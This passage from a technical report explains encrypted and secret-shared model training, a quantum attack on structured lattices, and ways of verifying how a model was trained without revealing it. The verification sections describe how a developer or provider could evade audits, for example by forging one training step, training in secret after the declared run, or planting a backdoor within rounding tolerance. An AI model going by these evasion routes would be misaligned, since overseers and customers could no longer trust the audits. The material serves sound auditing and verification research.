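(Δ*m*₁ + *e*₁)(Δ*m*₂ + *e*₂) = Δ²*m*₁*m*₂ + Δ(*m*₁*e*₂ + *m*₂*e*₁) + *e*₁*e*₂,

and the software then divides by Δ to restore the scale. The remaining error is roughly *m*₁*e*₂ + *m*₂*e*₁, so each multiplication can enlarge it. Ma (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in the Training Phase*, a master's thesis, explains how the CKKS scheme, which handles approximate decimal numbers, manages this growth. Its modulus *q* is a product of primes, and every multiplication uses up one of them. A ciphertext therefore allows a fixed number of multiplications in a row, called its levels. The training step above needs three, so a host that started with 12 levels would have to stop after four steps.

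To keep computing, the host refreshes the ciphertext by bootstrapping. It runs the decryption procedure on the noisy ciphertext using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a less noisy ciphertext of the same number without revealing the number or the key to the host. But bootstrapping is itself a long encrypted calculation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *FELID* that bootstrapping and matrix calculations took about 70% to 85% of the running time of an earlier system for encrypted fine-tuning.

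Neural networks also need functions that additions and multiplications cannot compute exactly, such as the sigmoid, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. The host has to use a polynomial instead, for example

σ(*x*) ≈ 0.5 + 0.25*x* − *x*³/48.

At *x* = 1 the polynomial gives 0.729, close to the true value of 0.731, but at *x* = 4 it gives 0.17 when the true value is 0.98. Engineers must therefore keep the inputs within a narrow range or use a longer polynomial, which takes more levels and more refreshing. Because the inputs are encrypted, nobody can check during the run whether they stay in range.

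Language models are harder to train this way because they use softmax, the function that sets how much each word influences the others, which requires exponentials, a division and a search for the largest value. Zhang and colleagues use a model that replaces softmax with a function of the distance between two words' vectors, which needs no division or search. They also fold other non-linear functions into the bootstrapping step and rearrange the data so that computing the distance takes three levels instead of seven. With these changes, fine-tuning a two-layer model with a batch of 16 examples took 650 seconds, an eightfold improvement, but leading language models have dozens of much wider layers.

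In this design, the host's original weights stay unencrypted on its side, while the customer's data and the trained additions to the model stay encrypted. This lets a customer fine-tune a proprietary model without either side revealing its secrets, except that the host must share the model's first layer, which the customer needs to prepare the data. The customer must still trust the host to carry out the agreed steps.

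### One multiplication on split numbers

Secure multi-party computation uses a second host instead of a secret key. The hospital splits each number into random shares, one for each host, that add up to it. In this example, sums wrap round at 100 (real systems often use 2⁶⁴), as hours wrap round at 12. The hospital can split *x* = 2 into 37 for host A and 65 for host B, because 37 + 65 = 102, which wraps to 2. Host A learns nothing about *x* from its share, because 37 is equally likely whatever *x* is.

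To add two secret numbers, each host adds its own shares, and the hosts exchange no messages. Multiplication is harder because the product (37 + 65) × (81 + 22) includes terms such as 37 × 22, whose factors are on different machines. The usual solution uses a random pair *a* and *b* and their product *c*, which the hosts also hold as shares:

| Number | Value | Host A's share | Host B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
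| *x* | 2 | 37 | 65 |
| *w* | 3 | 81 | 22 |
| *a* | 5 | 60 | 45 |
| *b* | 9 | 14 | 95 |
| *c* = *ab* | 45 | 88 | 57 |

The hosts multiply *x* by *w* as follows:

1. Each host subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *w*. Host A gets 77 and 67, and host B gets 20 and 27.
2. They send each other these results and add them, which gives *d* = *x* − *a* = 97 and *f* = *w* − *b* = 94. Both numbers look random because neither host knows *a* or *b*.
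3. Since *xw* = *c* + *db* + *fa* + *df*, each host computes *c* + *db* + *fa* from its own shares, and host A adds *df*. Host A ends with 4 and host B with 2.

The two results add up to 6, which is 3 × 2, and neither host has seen any of the three numbers. Each host sent two numbers, so with 64-bit numbers the multiplication required sending 32 bytes over the network. Each host also had to wait for the other's message before continuing. The hosts cannot reuse *a*, *b* and *c* to hide other numbers, so every multiplication needs a new set, either from a helper whom everyone trusts or from a slower cryptographic exchange between the hosts.

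Secrecy depends on the hosts not colluding. If A and B compare their shares, they recover every record at once, and the hospital may never find out. The hospital could hire two competing cloud companies, but a government with power over both could order them to hand over their shares. Spreading the hosts across countries with opposing interests would help, but messages between them would take longer to arrive. With more hosts, the hospital can also use Shamir's secret sharing, in which any *k* of *n* shares are enough to recover the number and fewer reveal nothing about it.

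Hosts can also misbehave without colluding. Many systems assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Some protocols catch a party that sends false values, but unless most parties are honest, none can guarantee that everyone gets the result. A host could therefore ruin a long training run by dropping out.

### A direct comparison on fashion photographs

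*PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) compares homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation on the same training task, using the public software libraries TenSEAL and CrypTen respectively. An existing transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) first turns each readable input into a list of numbers, called features. The framework then trains a small neural network on protected features, which avoids training a whole transformer under protection.

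It offers two degrees of privacy. Fully private training protects everything throughout, while semi-private training reveals the correct answers and the model's predictions to save time. Ma and colleagues found that semi-private multi-party training was about three times faster than fully private training. They also found that multi-party computation was much faster than homomorphic encryption, and that both came close to the accuracy of ordinary training.

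Ma's thesis of July 2025 used the same libraries and approach, and gives detailed figures. The motivating case was Bynder, a company that stores images for business customers and wanted its engineers to train on those images without seeing them. In place of Bynder's images, Ma took 20,895 photographs from DeepFashion, a public collection of clothing images, and sorted them into 46 categories. Ma used OpenAI's image model CLIP to convert each photograph into 512 features, then trained a single layer of weights to predict the category from them. Without this layer, CLIP was right only 5.3% of the time.

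The table gives the results after 20 passes through the data. Cross-entropy and squared error are two loss functions. Cross-entropy usually suits classification better, but it requires logarithms and exponentials.

| Method | Loss | Training time | Accuracy | Accuracy of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic, semi-private | Cross-entropy | 66.4 hours | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| Homomorphic, semi-private | Squared error | 68.3 hours | 58.5% | 58.9% |
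| Multi-party, semi-private | Cross-entropy | 1.2 hours | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Multi-party, semi-private | Squared error | 10 minutes | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Multi-party, fully private | Cross-entropy | 3.4 hours | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Multi-party, fully private | Squared error | 1.4 hours | 57.0% | 57.3% |

Ordinary training took 27 to 29 seconds in the homomorphic set-up and about one second in the multi-party set-up. With cross-entropy, homomorphic encryption therefore made training about 8,000 times slower, and fully private multi-party computation made it about 10,000 times slower. By comparison, fine-tuning on secure chips took 9% to 48% longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

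The threefold gain from semi-private training depends on the loss function. The thesis's cross-entropy runs also show a threefold gain, but with squared error, semi-private training was more than eight times faster. The amount of privacy lost in exchange for this speed depends on the data. A clothing category reveals little, but the correct answer in a hospital's training set may be the patient's diagnosis.

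The gap between the two methods is less certain than the table suggests. The tests used different training software, and the homomorphic test ran on one core of a laptop-class Apple processor while the multi-party test ran on two small cloud machines. Fuller ciphertexts would also have improved the homomorphic result, since each had room for 4,096 numbers and Ma put only one photograph's features in it. Other choices favored the homomorphic method, because its runs encrypted only the prediction step and one computer acted as both the data owner and the trainer. Ma did not attempt fully private homomorphic training because it would have taken too long.

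Ma estimated that the homomorphic job would send 156 gigabytes between owner and trainer, mostly encrypted features. The fully private multi-party job with cross-entropy sent less data, 64 gigabytes, but needed 1.13 million rounds of messages. Using squared error instead reduced this to about 58,000 rounds. Both cloud machines were in the same Amazon data-centre zone, where a message and its reply took less than a millisecond. If the machines were far enough apart for each round to take 20 milliseconds, the cross-entropy job would spend more than six hours just waiting for messages.

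Speed and secrecy also conflict in that arrangement. Amazon operated both machines, so it could have combined the shares. This was acceptable for timing an experiment, but a hospital that wanted protection from Amazon would have to put at least one share on a machine Amazon didn't operate.

Someone must also be able to read the original images to extract the features. Bynder could do this in the service its customers already use, with their consent. A hospital would need enough computing power to run the transformer itself. It would still have to encrypt the features before uploading them, because researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from unencrypted features.

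### The largest models so far

The largest published cases appear to be fine-tuning jobs on models of about a billion parameters or fewer. For homomorphic encryption, *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with roughly one billion parameters. Remote machines do most of the calculation on encrypted data and gradients. The data owner directs the training and needs little computing power, but has to stay connected throughout. The paper reports how well the model learned separately from the speed of the encrypted calculations, so it is better evidence that the method is feasible than that anyone has completed such a run under encryption.

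The largest model fine-tuned with multi-party computation is RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model with about 355 million parameters. In *SecP-Tuning*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues note that work on language models in this setting has mostly been limited to running them, because fine-tuning is so much more demanding. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts a short set of numbers placed before the input. *SecFwT* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the two main savings. The software uses only forward passes instead of working backwards through the model to find gradients, and it replaces softmax with a form of attention that takes less computation.

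These systems make training practical by doing very little of it. Pretraining has to adjust every weight over an enormous amount of text, so it would lose most of that advantage. At Ma's 10,000-fold slowdown, a one-month pretraining run would take more than 800 years. Better algorithms and specialized chips could greatly reduce the slowdown. For example, the company DESILO (2026) has announced a homomorphic encryption scheme designed for faster matrix multiplication, co-written by Craig Gentry, who invented fully homomorphic encryption. But the announcement contains no training results.

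### What federated learning leaves visible

Federated learning avoids most of this overhead because each participant trains on readable data on its own machines and shares only model updates. The aggregator usually takes a weighted average of these updates. For example, if training sets one model weight to 3.2 at a hospital with 300 records and to 3.6 at a hospital with 100, the average weighted by record count is 0.75 × 3.2 + 0.25 × 3.6 = 3.3, which becomes the shared weight.

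In federated learning, the records stay at each hospital, but the aggregator sees each hospital's update, which can reveal traces of those records. Every hospital also receives the shared model at the start of each round, as Guo and colleagues describe. Federated learning therefore does not suit a developer that wants to keep its weights secret from the data owners.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates using the same idea as secret shares. One hospital adds a random number to its update and another subtracts the same number from its own, so the numbers cancel in the total and the aggregator learns only the sum. If there are only two hospitals, each can find the other's update by subtracting its own from the total. All the hospitals can still see the shared model.

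### The lattice results of November 2026

Efficient homomorphic encryption depends on an unproven assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The assumption is that nobody can feasibly solve the learning with errors (LWE) problem, which is to find *s* from many pairs (*a*, *b*) when each *b* contains a small error. CKKS relies on a structured version, Ring-LWE, in which polynomials replace unrelated random numbers. This structure makes calculation much faster, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

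On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that exploits this structure. It solves some structured lattice problems faster than any earlier method once the keys are large enough. The main targets were ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to resist quantum computers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that an independent group of 21 cryptographers estimated the computation needed to break today's encryption this way at a number with at least 302 digits. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that the research found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers.

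According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out that the result affects the mathematics behind CKKS and BFV, two efficient homomorphic encryption schemes. GSW, a much slower scheme based on plain LWE, is unaffected. The reassuring cost estimate also does not apply directly to homomorphic encryption, which uses larger keys than the standards the estimate covers. Ma's polynomials had 8,192 coefficients, compared with 256 in ML-KEM.

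The attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, so nobody can carry it out today. The risk is to data that must stay secret for decades, since a host could keep a hospital's encrypted records and wait for better machines and algorithms. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the review group expects researchers to improve the attack soon.

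The group recommends combining encryption schemes based on different mathematics. That works for sending messages, but a host cannot compute on homomorphic ciphertexts wrapped in a second, ordinary layer of encryption. A cautious data owner would have to choose larger security margins or move to plain LWE, and either would slow training further. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which plain LWE relies on.

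Additive secret shares do not depend on lattices. A single share is a random number, so no computer, even a quantum one, can recover the record from it. The hosts still need ordinary encryption on the connections that carry the shares, because an eavesdropper who collected both could add them to recover the record.

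## Proving how a model was trained without revealing it

A verifier may want to know facts about a training run that the developer would rather keep private. A regulator may ask how much computing the run used. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk. But Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that the regulator must rely on the developer's own figure. A publisher may ask whether the training data included its books, and a customer who pays for fine-tuning may ask whether the provider followed the agreed procedure. Anyone relying on a safety test of one model may ask whether a second model was derived from the tested one.

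Keeping training secret does not prove how it was done. If a developer trains a model inside sealed hardware or on encrypted data, outsiders see only the electricity used and the encrypted file produced. That file looks the same after one pass through the data as after three. Ordinary attestation also identifies the program that started, but not the records it read or the number of steps it completed.

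### Repeating part of the run

The simplest evidence comes from doing some of the work again. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to rules on large training runs, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* The procedure has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and publishes a commitment to each one, as well as to the data and code.
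2. After the run, the verifier picks some of the intervals at random.
3. For each of these, the developer supplies the opening checkpoint and the batches of data that followed.
4. The verifier repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next committed checkpoint.

The developer has to make its commitments before the verifier picks which intervals to repeat. Otherwise, the developer could run those intervals honestly and invent the rest. Repeating 1% of the steps takes only about 1% of the run's compute.

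However, whoever repeats the training steps needs the weights and the data. Baker and colleagues would have the steps repeated in one of their jointly secured clusters. The verifier would supply and guard the chips, while the developer's side would supervise the operators and limit what information leaves the cluster, ideally to a yes or a no.

A developer might also forge a record that passes the check, using code or data designed to reproduce results the developer never computed in the ordinary way. Choi and colleagues proposed further tests against such forgeries in 2023, but Baker and colleagues still list detecting such code and data as an open research problem.

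### The odds of catching a forgery

Suppose the developer forged a share *p* of the steps and the verifier checks *k* steps at random. One check misses the forgery with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of detection is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 1% and *k* is 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The result does not depend on the length of the run, so 300 checks are as good for a million steps as for ten thousand, provided the forged share is the same.

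| Forged steps | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99.996% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| One step in 100,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

The bottom row is a problem because a developer could use a single step to replace the weights with a set it had trained elsewhere. A verifier with access to the checkpoints could expose a crude swap by looking first at where the weights changed most. A swap spread over a few dozen steps would be harder to catch.

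The formula also covers only recorded steps. If a developer honestly completes its declared run and then trains the model further in secret, *p* is zero and no number of checks will find the extra training. Detecting it requires verifying that the record is complete, which depends on accounting for the chips.

### Getting the same numbers twice

Replay relies on an honest repeat giving the same answer, but on GPUs it often doesn't. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run. These small differences can grow over later steps, and if even one bit differs, the hashes won't match.

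One remedy is to accept results that are close enough, which gives a forger some room to alter them. The other is to force the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown from a fixed order by training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. Each step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the delay came from computing gradients (the backward pass) for attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another.

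Baker and colleagues think developers can control these variations without major new research. The measurements support this view for the arrangement tested, in which each GPU stores a share of the model. The measurements are less encouraging for tensor parallelism, in which the GPUs in a machine split the calculation of each layer. For large messages, the standard settings that fixed the order reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software for this case.

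The verifier also needs the same kind of chip, or an accurate emulation of it, because different chips round differently. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating an AI chip would cost around 10,000 times as much as running it normally. Chips also make undetected errors, roughly one every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run on the scale of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. A strict verifier would therefore find some mismatches even in an honest run, and a dishonest developer could claim that a mismatch caused by forgery was another chip error.

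### Checking a fine-tune of a hidden model

AFTune is Jin and colleagues' system for checking fine-tuning done on a provider's ordinary GPUs. It runs the replay in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's side, so the customer sees the result of the check but not the weights.

The TEE had only 16 gigabytes of memory in the tests, too little for a whole large model, so AFTune divides the run into a grid of blocks. One block might cover four layers for eight training steps. The provider stores the numbers that cross the edges of each block: the intermediate results passed from layer to layer, the gradients passed back, and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end. It sends hashes of them to the customer. After the run, the customer picks some blocks to check. For each one, the TEE compares the stored numbers with the hashes, repeats the calculation and checks that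 the results agree within a tolerance.

The provider computes the hashes itself, but each block's output is the next block's input, so a false hash causes a mismatch when someone checks the block that should have produced it. The chain starts from a hash of the base model, which the provider must publish before any contract, and a hash of the customer's own data. The provider cannot change either one later. A full check therefore also shows that the fine-tuned model was derived from that base model.

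Jin and colleagues tested whether a provider could hide an attack within the tolerance. They searched for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a backdoor or make the model give chosen wrong answers. That change was orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. AFTune can also check the finished model's answers, but for that check the gap between attacks and rounding errors disappeared at 16-bit precision, so Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers for it.

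They also calculated how often sampling would catch a dishonest provider. The table gives their figures for an 8-billion-parameter model, with blocks of four layers and eight steps.

| What the provider does | What the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips 25% of the steps | 5% of all blocks | 87% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20% of all blocks | 36% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10% of the blocks where data enters | 98% |
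| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50% |

Under-training is the most likely fraud because it saves the provider money, and it is also the easiest to catch. A customer worried about poisoned data gains much more from checking the right blocks than from checking more blocks. Tampering at one step can fit inside a single block, so the customer's chance of finding it equals the share of blocks checked.

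Recording the evidence slowed full fine-tuning by 11% to 36% on language models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and LoRA fine-tuning by 13% to 17%. The full fine-tuning runs used a simple optimiser. With AdamW, which is more complex, the overhead on the smaller model rose from 21% to 33% because there was more to store and hash.

Checking is much slower than training. Checking one block of the 8-billion-parameter model took 48 seconds in the TEE, and a job of 2,048 examples, which trained in 76 seconds, contains at least 128 blocks. Checking them all would take about 1.7 hours of TEE time, although several TEEs could share the work. The design therefore depends on sampling, and checking 5% of the blocks takes around five minutes.

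### Attesting every step

A developer can also keep the weights secret by doing the whole training run inside protected hardware that signs a statement about the result, a method called property attestation. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for language models, built on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. The signed report contains hashes of the model's design, the settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the dataset and the finished weights. It is a signed claim that the stated training program produced those weights from the other four items. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from someone it trusts and never sees the model or the data.

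The dataset caused the main difficulty. It is often too large for protected memory, so the program reads records from the host's disk as it needs them, and the host could swap a record after the program had measured it. The system therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. Training shuffles the data, so an ordinary running hash would differ with every shuffle. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead multiply the hashes together,

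*h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) (mod *q*),

where *dᵢ* is the record at position *i* and *q* is a prime number 2,048 bits long. A product is the same in any order, so shuffling makes no difference. Including the position exposes a host that supplies the wrong record when the program asks for number 17.

With data on disk, this added 6% to the training time of a small model, GPT-2, and 1% to 2% to the fine-tuning time of models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison runs also used confidential mode, so these figures exclude its slowdown. Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the task, so it slows light tasks proportionally more. For example, calculating simple statistics about a dataset took 9.6 hours instead of 5.5.

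A hash identifies a dataset without describing it, so it can't show what the data excludes. To show that the data contains no pirated books, the developer would have to run a search program over all of it inside the trusted execution environment and attest the result, and the verifier would have to agree that the search was good enough. The search might still miss paraphrased or translated copies.

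Attestations can also be linked to show that one model was derived from another. For example, the reports on two training runs show this if the hash of the first run's output model matches the hash of the model that the second run fine-tuned.

Property attestation suits a customer who rents protected hardware and wants certainty about every step. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work, so their system does not yet cover large pretraining runs. AFTune suits a customer whose provider trains on ordinary GPUs, but it gives only probabilistic assurance unless the customer pays to check everything. Both designs inherit the weaknesses of TEEs.

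### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof of training relies on mathematics rather than a chip maker's keys. The developer commits to its data and weights, runs a training step, and produces a short proof that the committed inputs lead to the committed output. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a training step consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose a developer claims that *AB* = *C*, where

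*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8] and *C* = [19 22; 43 50].

The semicolons separate the rows. The verifier picks a random vector, such as *r* = (1, 2), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr* instead of repeating the multiplication. Both equal (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, *Cr* would have been (63, 145) and the check would have failed. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this method, known as Freivalds' algorithm, needs about 5,000 times fewer multiplications than the full calculation. Proof systems for neural networks use a related method called sumcheck, together with commitments that hide the numbers.

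Rounding on a GPU can make the check fail even when *C* is correct, because *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* add the same numbers in different orders. Existing systems therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, in which order does not matter. The verifier wanted to check the training step the GPU ran, but the resulting proof covers only a close approximation of it.

Producing the proofs is also slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported computing requirements. VeriLoRA, a system for LoRA fine-tuning, takes two to four minutes to prove one step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps on the largest model would take nearly three days. Proof systems are slow partly because they work with numbers up to 256 bits wide, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16, and because they must account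 for every intermediate result. For one step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it can run on one GPU only because it handles the layers one at a time.

Proving a narrower claim takes less computation. VeriDP proves only that a training run took the steps that differential privacy requires, which would let a patient or regulator check a hospital's claim to have used it. It has handled models of up to 11 million parameters. Another system, zkLLMPoT, proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks. The computation required does not grow with the length of the training, but a good score is weak evidence about how the developer trained the model.

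*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) also objects that these proofs do not hide the training procedure. The verifier's program has to encode the steps it checks, and developers often treat those steps as trade secrets. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run with these methods would multiply the computing it requires by roughly 500,000. At that rate, a month-long run would take about 40,000 years on the same machines.

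### A blueprint for the largest runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this cost comes from existing methods, not from zero-knowledge proofs in general. In their design, published in June 2026, the developer replays sampled parts of the training run on its own machines and proves to the verifier that the replay matches the record.

**Commitments before training.** The developer writes a specification of one complete training step, including the shape of every layer, the precision of the numbers and the order of additions. It then publishes a single hash,

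H(H(specification) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(*w*₀)),

where root means the root of a Merkle tree and *w*₀ is the set of starting weights. The specification itself stays private. The verifier's checking program is public and works for any model, because it reads the specification as a secret input. This is the answer to the trade-secret objection, although the verifier can still infer the number of layers and the model's rough size. To tie the paperwork to real machines, the verifier picks random records from the committed data, and the developer runs one step on them and proves it.

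**Hashes during training.** At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer. The developer adds the step's commitments to a chain that works like the register in a measured boot,

*Aₜ* = H(*Aₜ*₋₁ ‖ *Cₜ* ‖ *hₜ* ‖ *t*),

in which *Cₜ* commits to the weights and other results of step *t*, and *hₜ* is a fingerprint of the network traffic. Before training begins, the verifier commits to a secret random number that will decide which steps to check. It reveals the number only after signing the end of the chain, so neither side can adapt to the other.

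A developer could still invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The verifier therefore installs network taps, which are devices on the cables between machines that hash the traffic independently. Early users could instead rely on network cards that attest their own software, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider these weaker than taps against a well-resourced opponent.

To challenge the developer, the verifier specifies a training step, a layer and some random positions in the results. The developer loads the stored weights for that step, repeats the computation on its GPUs and looks up the values at those positions.

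A zero-knowledge program checks that each number matches the commitments and, where relevant, the tap's record. It then recalculates the sampled entries, reproducing the GPU's rounding. With 4,605 sampled entries, the chance of missing a forgery that affects 1% of all entries is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes but no weights or data.

If the developer promised to stay below a certain amount of computing, each step's proof can also add that step's operations to a running total and check the total against the limit. Cheating on the total leaves fairly obvious traces, because a larger model has weights of the wrong shape and extra steps produce extra traffic at the taps. If the developer used α times as much data as it declared, *Q* random checks of the inputs detect this with probability 1 − α⁻*Q*, so seven checks detect a doubling 99% of the time.

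Claims about the content of the data are harder to establish. The developer can run a public classifier on a random sample of the committed records inside the proof. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance that the true share of flagged records exceeds the share in a sample of *n* records by more than *e* is at most exp(−2*ne*²). About 15,000 records are enough to be 95% sure that the true share is at most one percentage point above the sample's. But a developer could still hide a great deal of forbidden text in one percent of a pretraining dataset.

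### What the blueprint would cost

The estimates are for a run like that of Llama 3.1, with a budget of $100 million.

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of additions | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8 GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes better software than the version tested |
| Storing weights for 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Calculation |
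| About 10,600 challenges of various sizes | 0.33% | Estimate that assumes a speed of proving |

The total comes to about 2% to 10%. Only the first item is based on a measurement of the full training step, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made on a model nearly sixty times smaller than the one in the estimate. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

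Comparing this total with the 500,000-fold figure overstates the improvement, because the blueprint proves only a small part of the run. By its estimates, proving one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the training budget, and each proof would still only sample the numbers within its step. Most of the saving comes from accepting a chance of missing something. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a single well-chosen false step would escape most audits. An audit that checks 1,000 of the 100,000 steps has about a 1% chance of catching it.

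Eighty-one terabytes would hold the weights from only 100 steps, so the verifier would have to issue its challenges in short windows before the developer deletes the old weights. Storing every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81,000 terabytes. The developer could instead keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps in between, but only if the training is perfectly repeatable. The 81 terabytes also cover only the 16-bit weights. Checking the optimiser's updates would also require storing its running averages, which would make the total several times higher.

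### What the blueprint leaves out

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every word. It does not yet cover runs spread over several data centres, reinforcement learning after pretraining, or mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few specialised parts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models increasingly matter for the most capable models. A regulator who adopted the scheme now could verify only a kind of run that leading developers may be moving away from.

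The paper lists thirteen open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass. Earlier systems have proved training steps in whole-number arithmetic. One of them, zkDL, takes under a second per batch for a network of 10 million parameters. But nobody has proved a training step for a language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, even at a million parameters. If that were impossible, the protocol would need a new design. Another problem is translating between the numbers in the developer's record and the bytes on the cable, because the bytes depend on the settings of NVIDIA's communication software.

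The taps also capture only traffic between machines, so the verifier has to rely on the developer's own hashes for data that moves between GPUs inside one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that GPUs with built-in TEEs might one day verify this data, but that would bring back some of the trust in chip makers that the design was meant to avoid.

Taps between machines conflict with confidential training. To match the traffic with the developer's record, a tap must read the gradients and weights, which a developer on a rival's cluster would want to encrypt. Baker and colleagues note that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key. A developer who encrypts the traffic would therefore have to give the tap a key and ensure that nobody, including the host whose building contains the tap, could extract the key or the weights from it.

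## Checking AI rules between regulators, developers and rival states

A developer can show what it trained by giving an inspector's network tap the key to decrypt its traffic, but the inspector could then also obtain the model's weights. This conflict between showing compliance and protecting secrets is known as the transparency-security trade-off.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, traces the trade-off between verification and secrecy through older agreements. Inspectors who examine nuclear weapons at a military base may also learn the base's weak points. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because effective checks would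 have intruded on the trade secrets of the civilian biotechnology industry.

The trade-off is severe when the information is sensitive and when the check reveals more than the agreement requires. It is milder when spies already know what an inspection might reveal. Training runs contain highly sensitive information, so most technical proposals try to limit what the check reveals.

### Thresholds that rest on the developer's word

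Domestic regulators face the trade-off too. A developer whose model passes the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A common estimate of the computing used to train a dense model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold. But leading developers often keep both numbers secret, so a regulator cannot do the sum without asking them.

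According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check these figures or detect a training run that a developer has left out. A 2023 US executive order also required reports from cloud companies with very large clusters, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The United Kingdom tests models by voluntary agreement, so it is unclear what happens if a developer stops cooperating.

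A developer can also stay under a threshold without misreporting anything. It can divide the training among several providers or countries, or use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

The right threshold is also hard to choose. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶ operations, because the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months. But most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. The higher threshold would have missed most of them, which outsiders know only because Anthropic disclosed the figures in December.

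### Testing a model that the auditor cannot see

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, so a regulator may prefer to test the model itself. The auditor must then keep its test questions secret too, because a developer who sees them can train the model to answer them.

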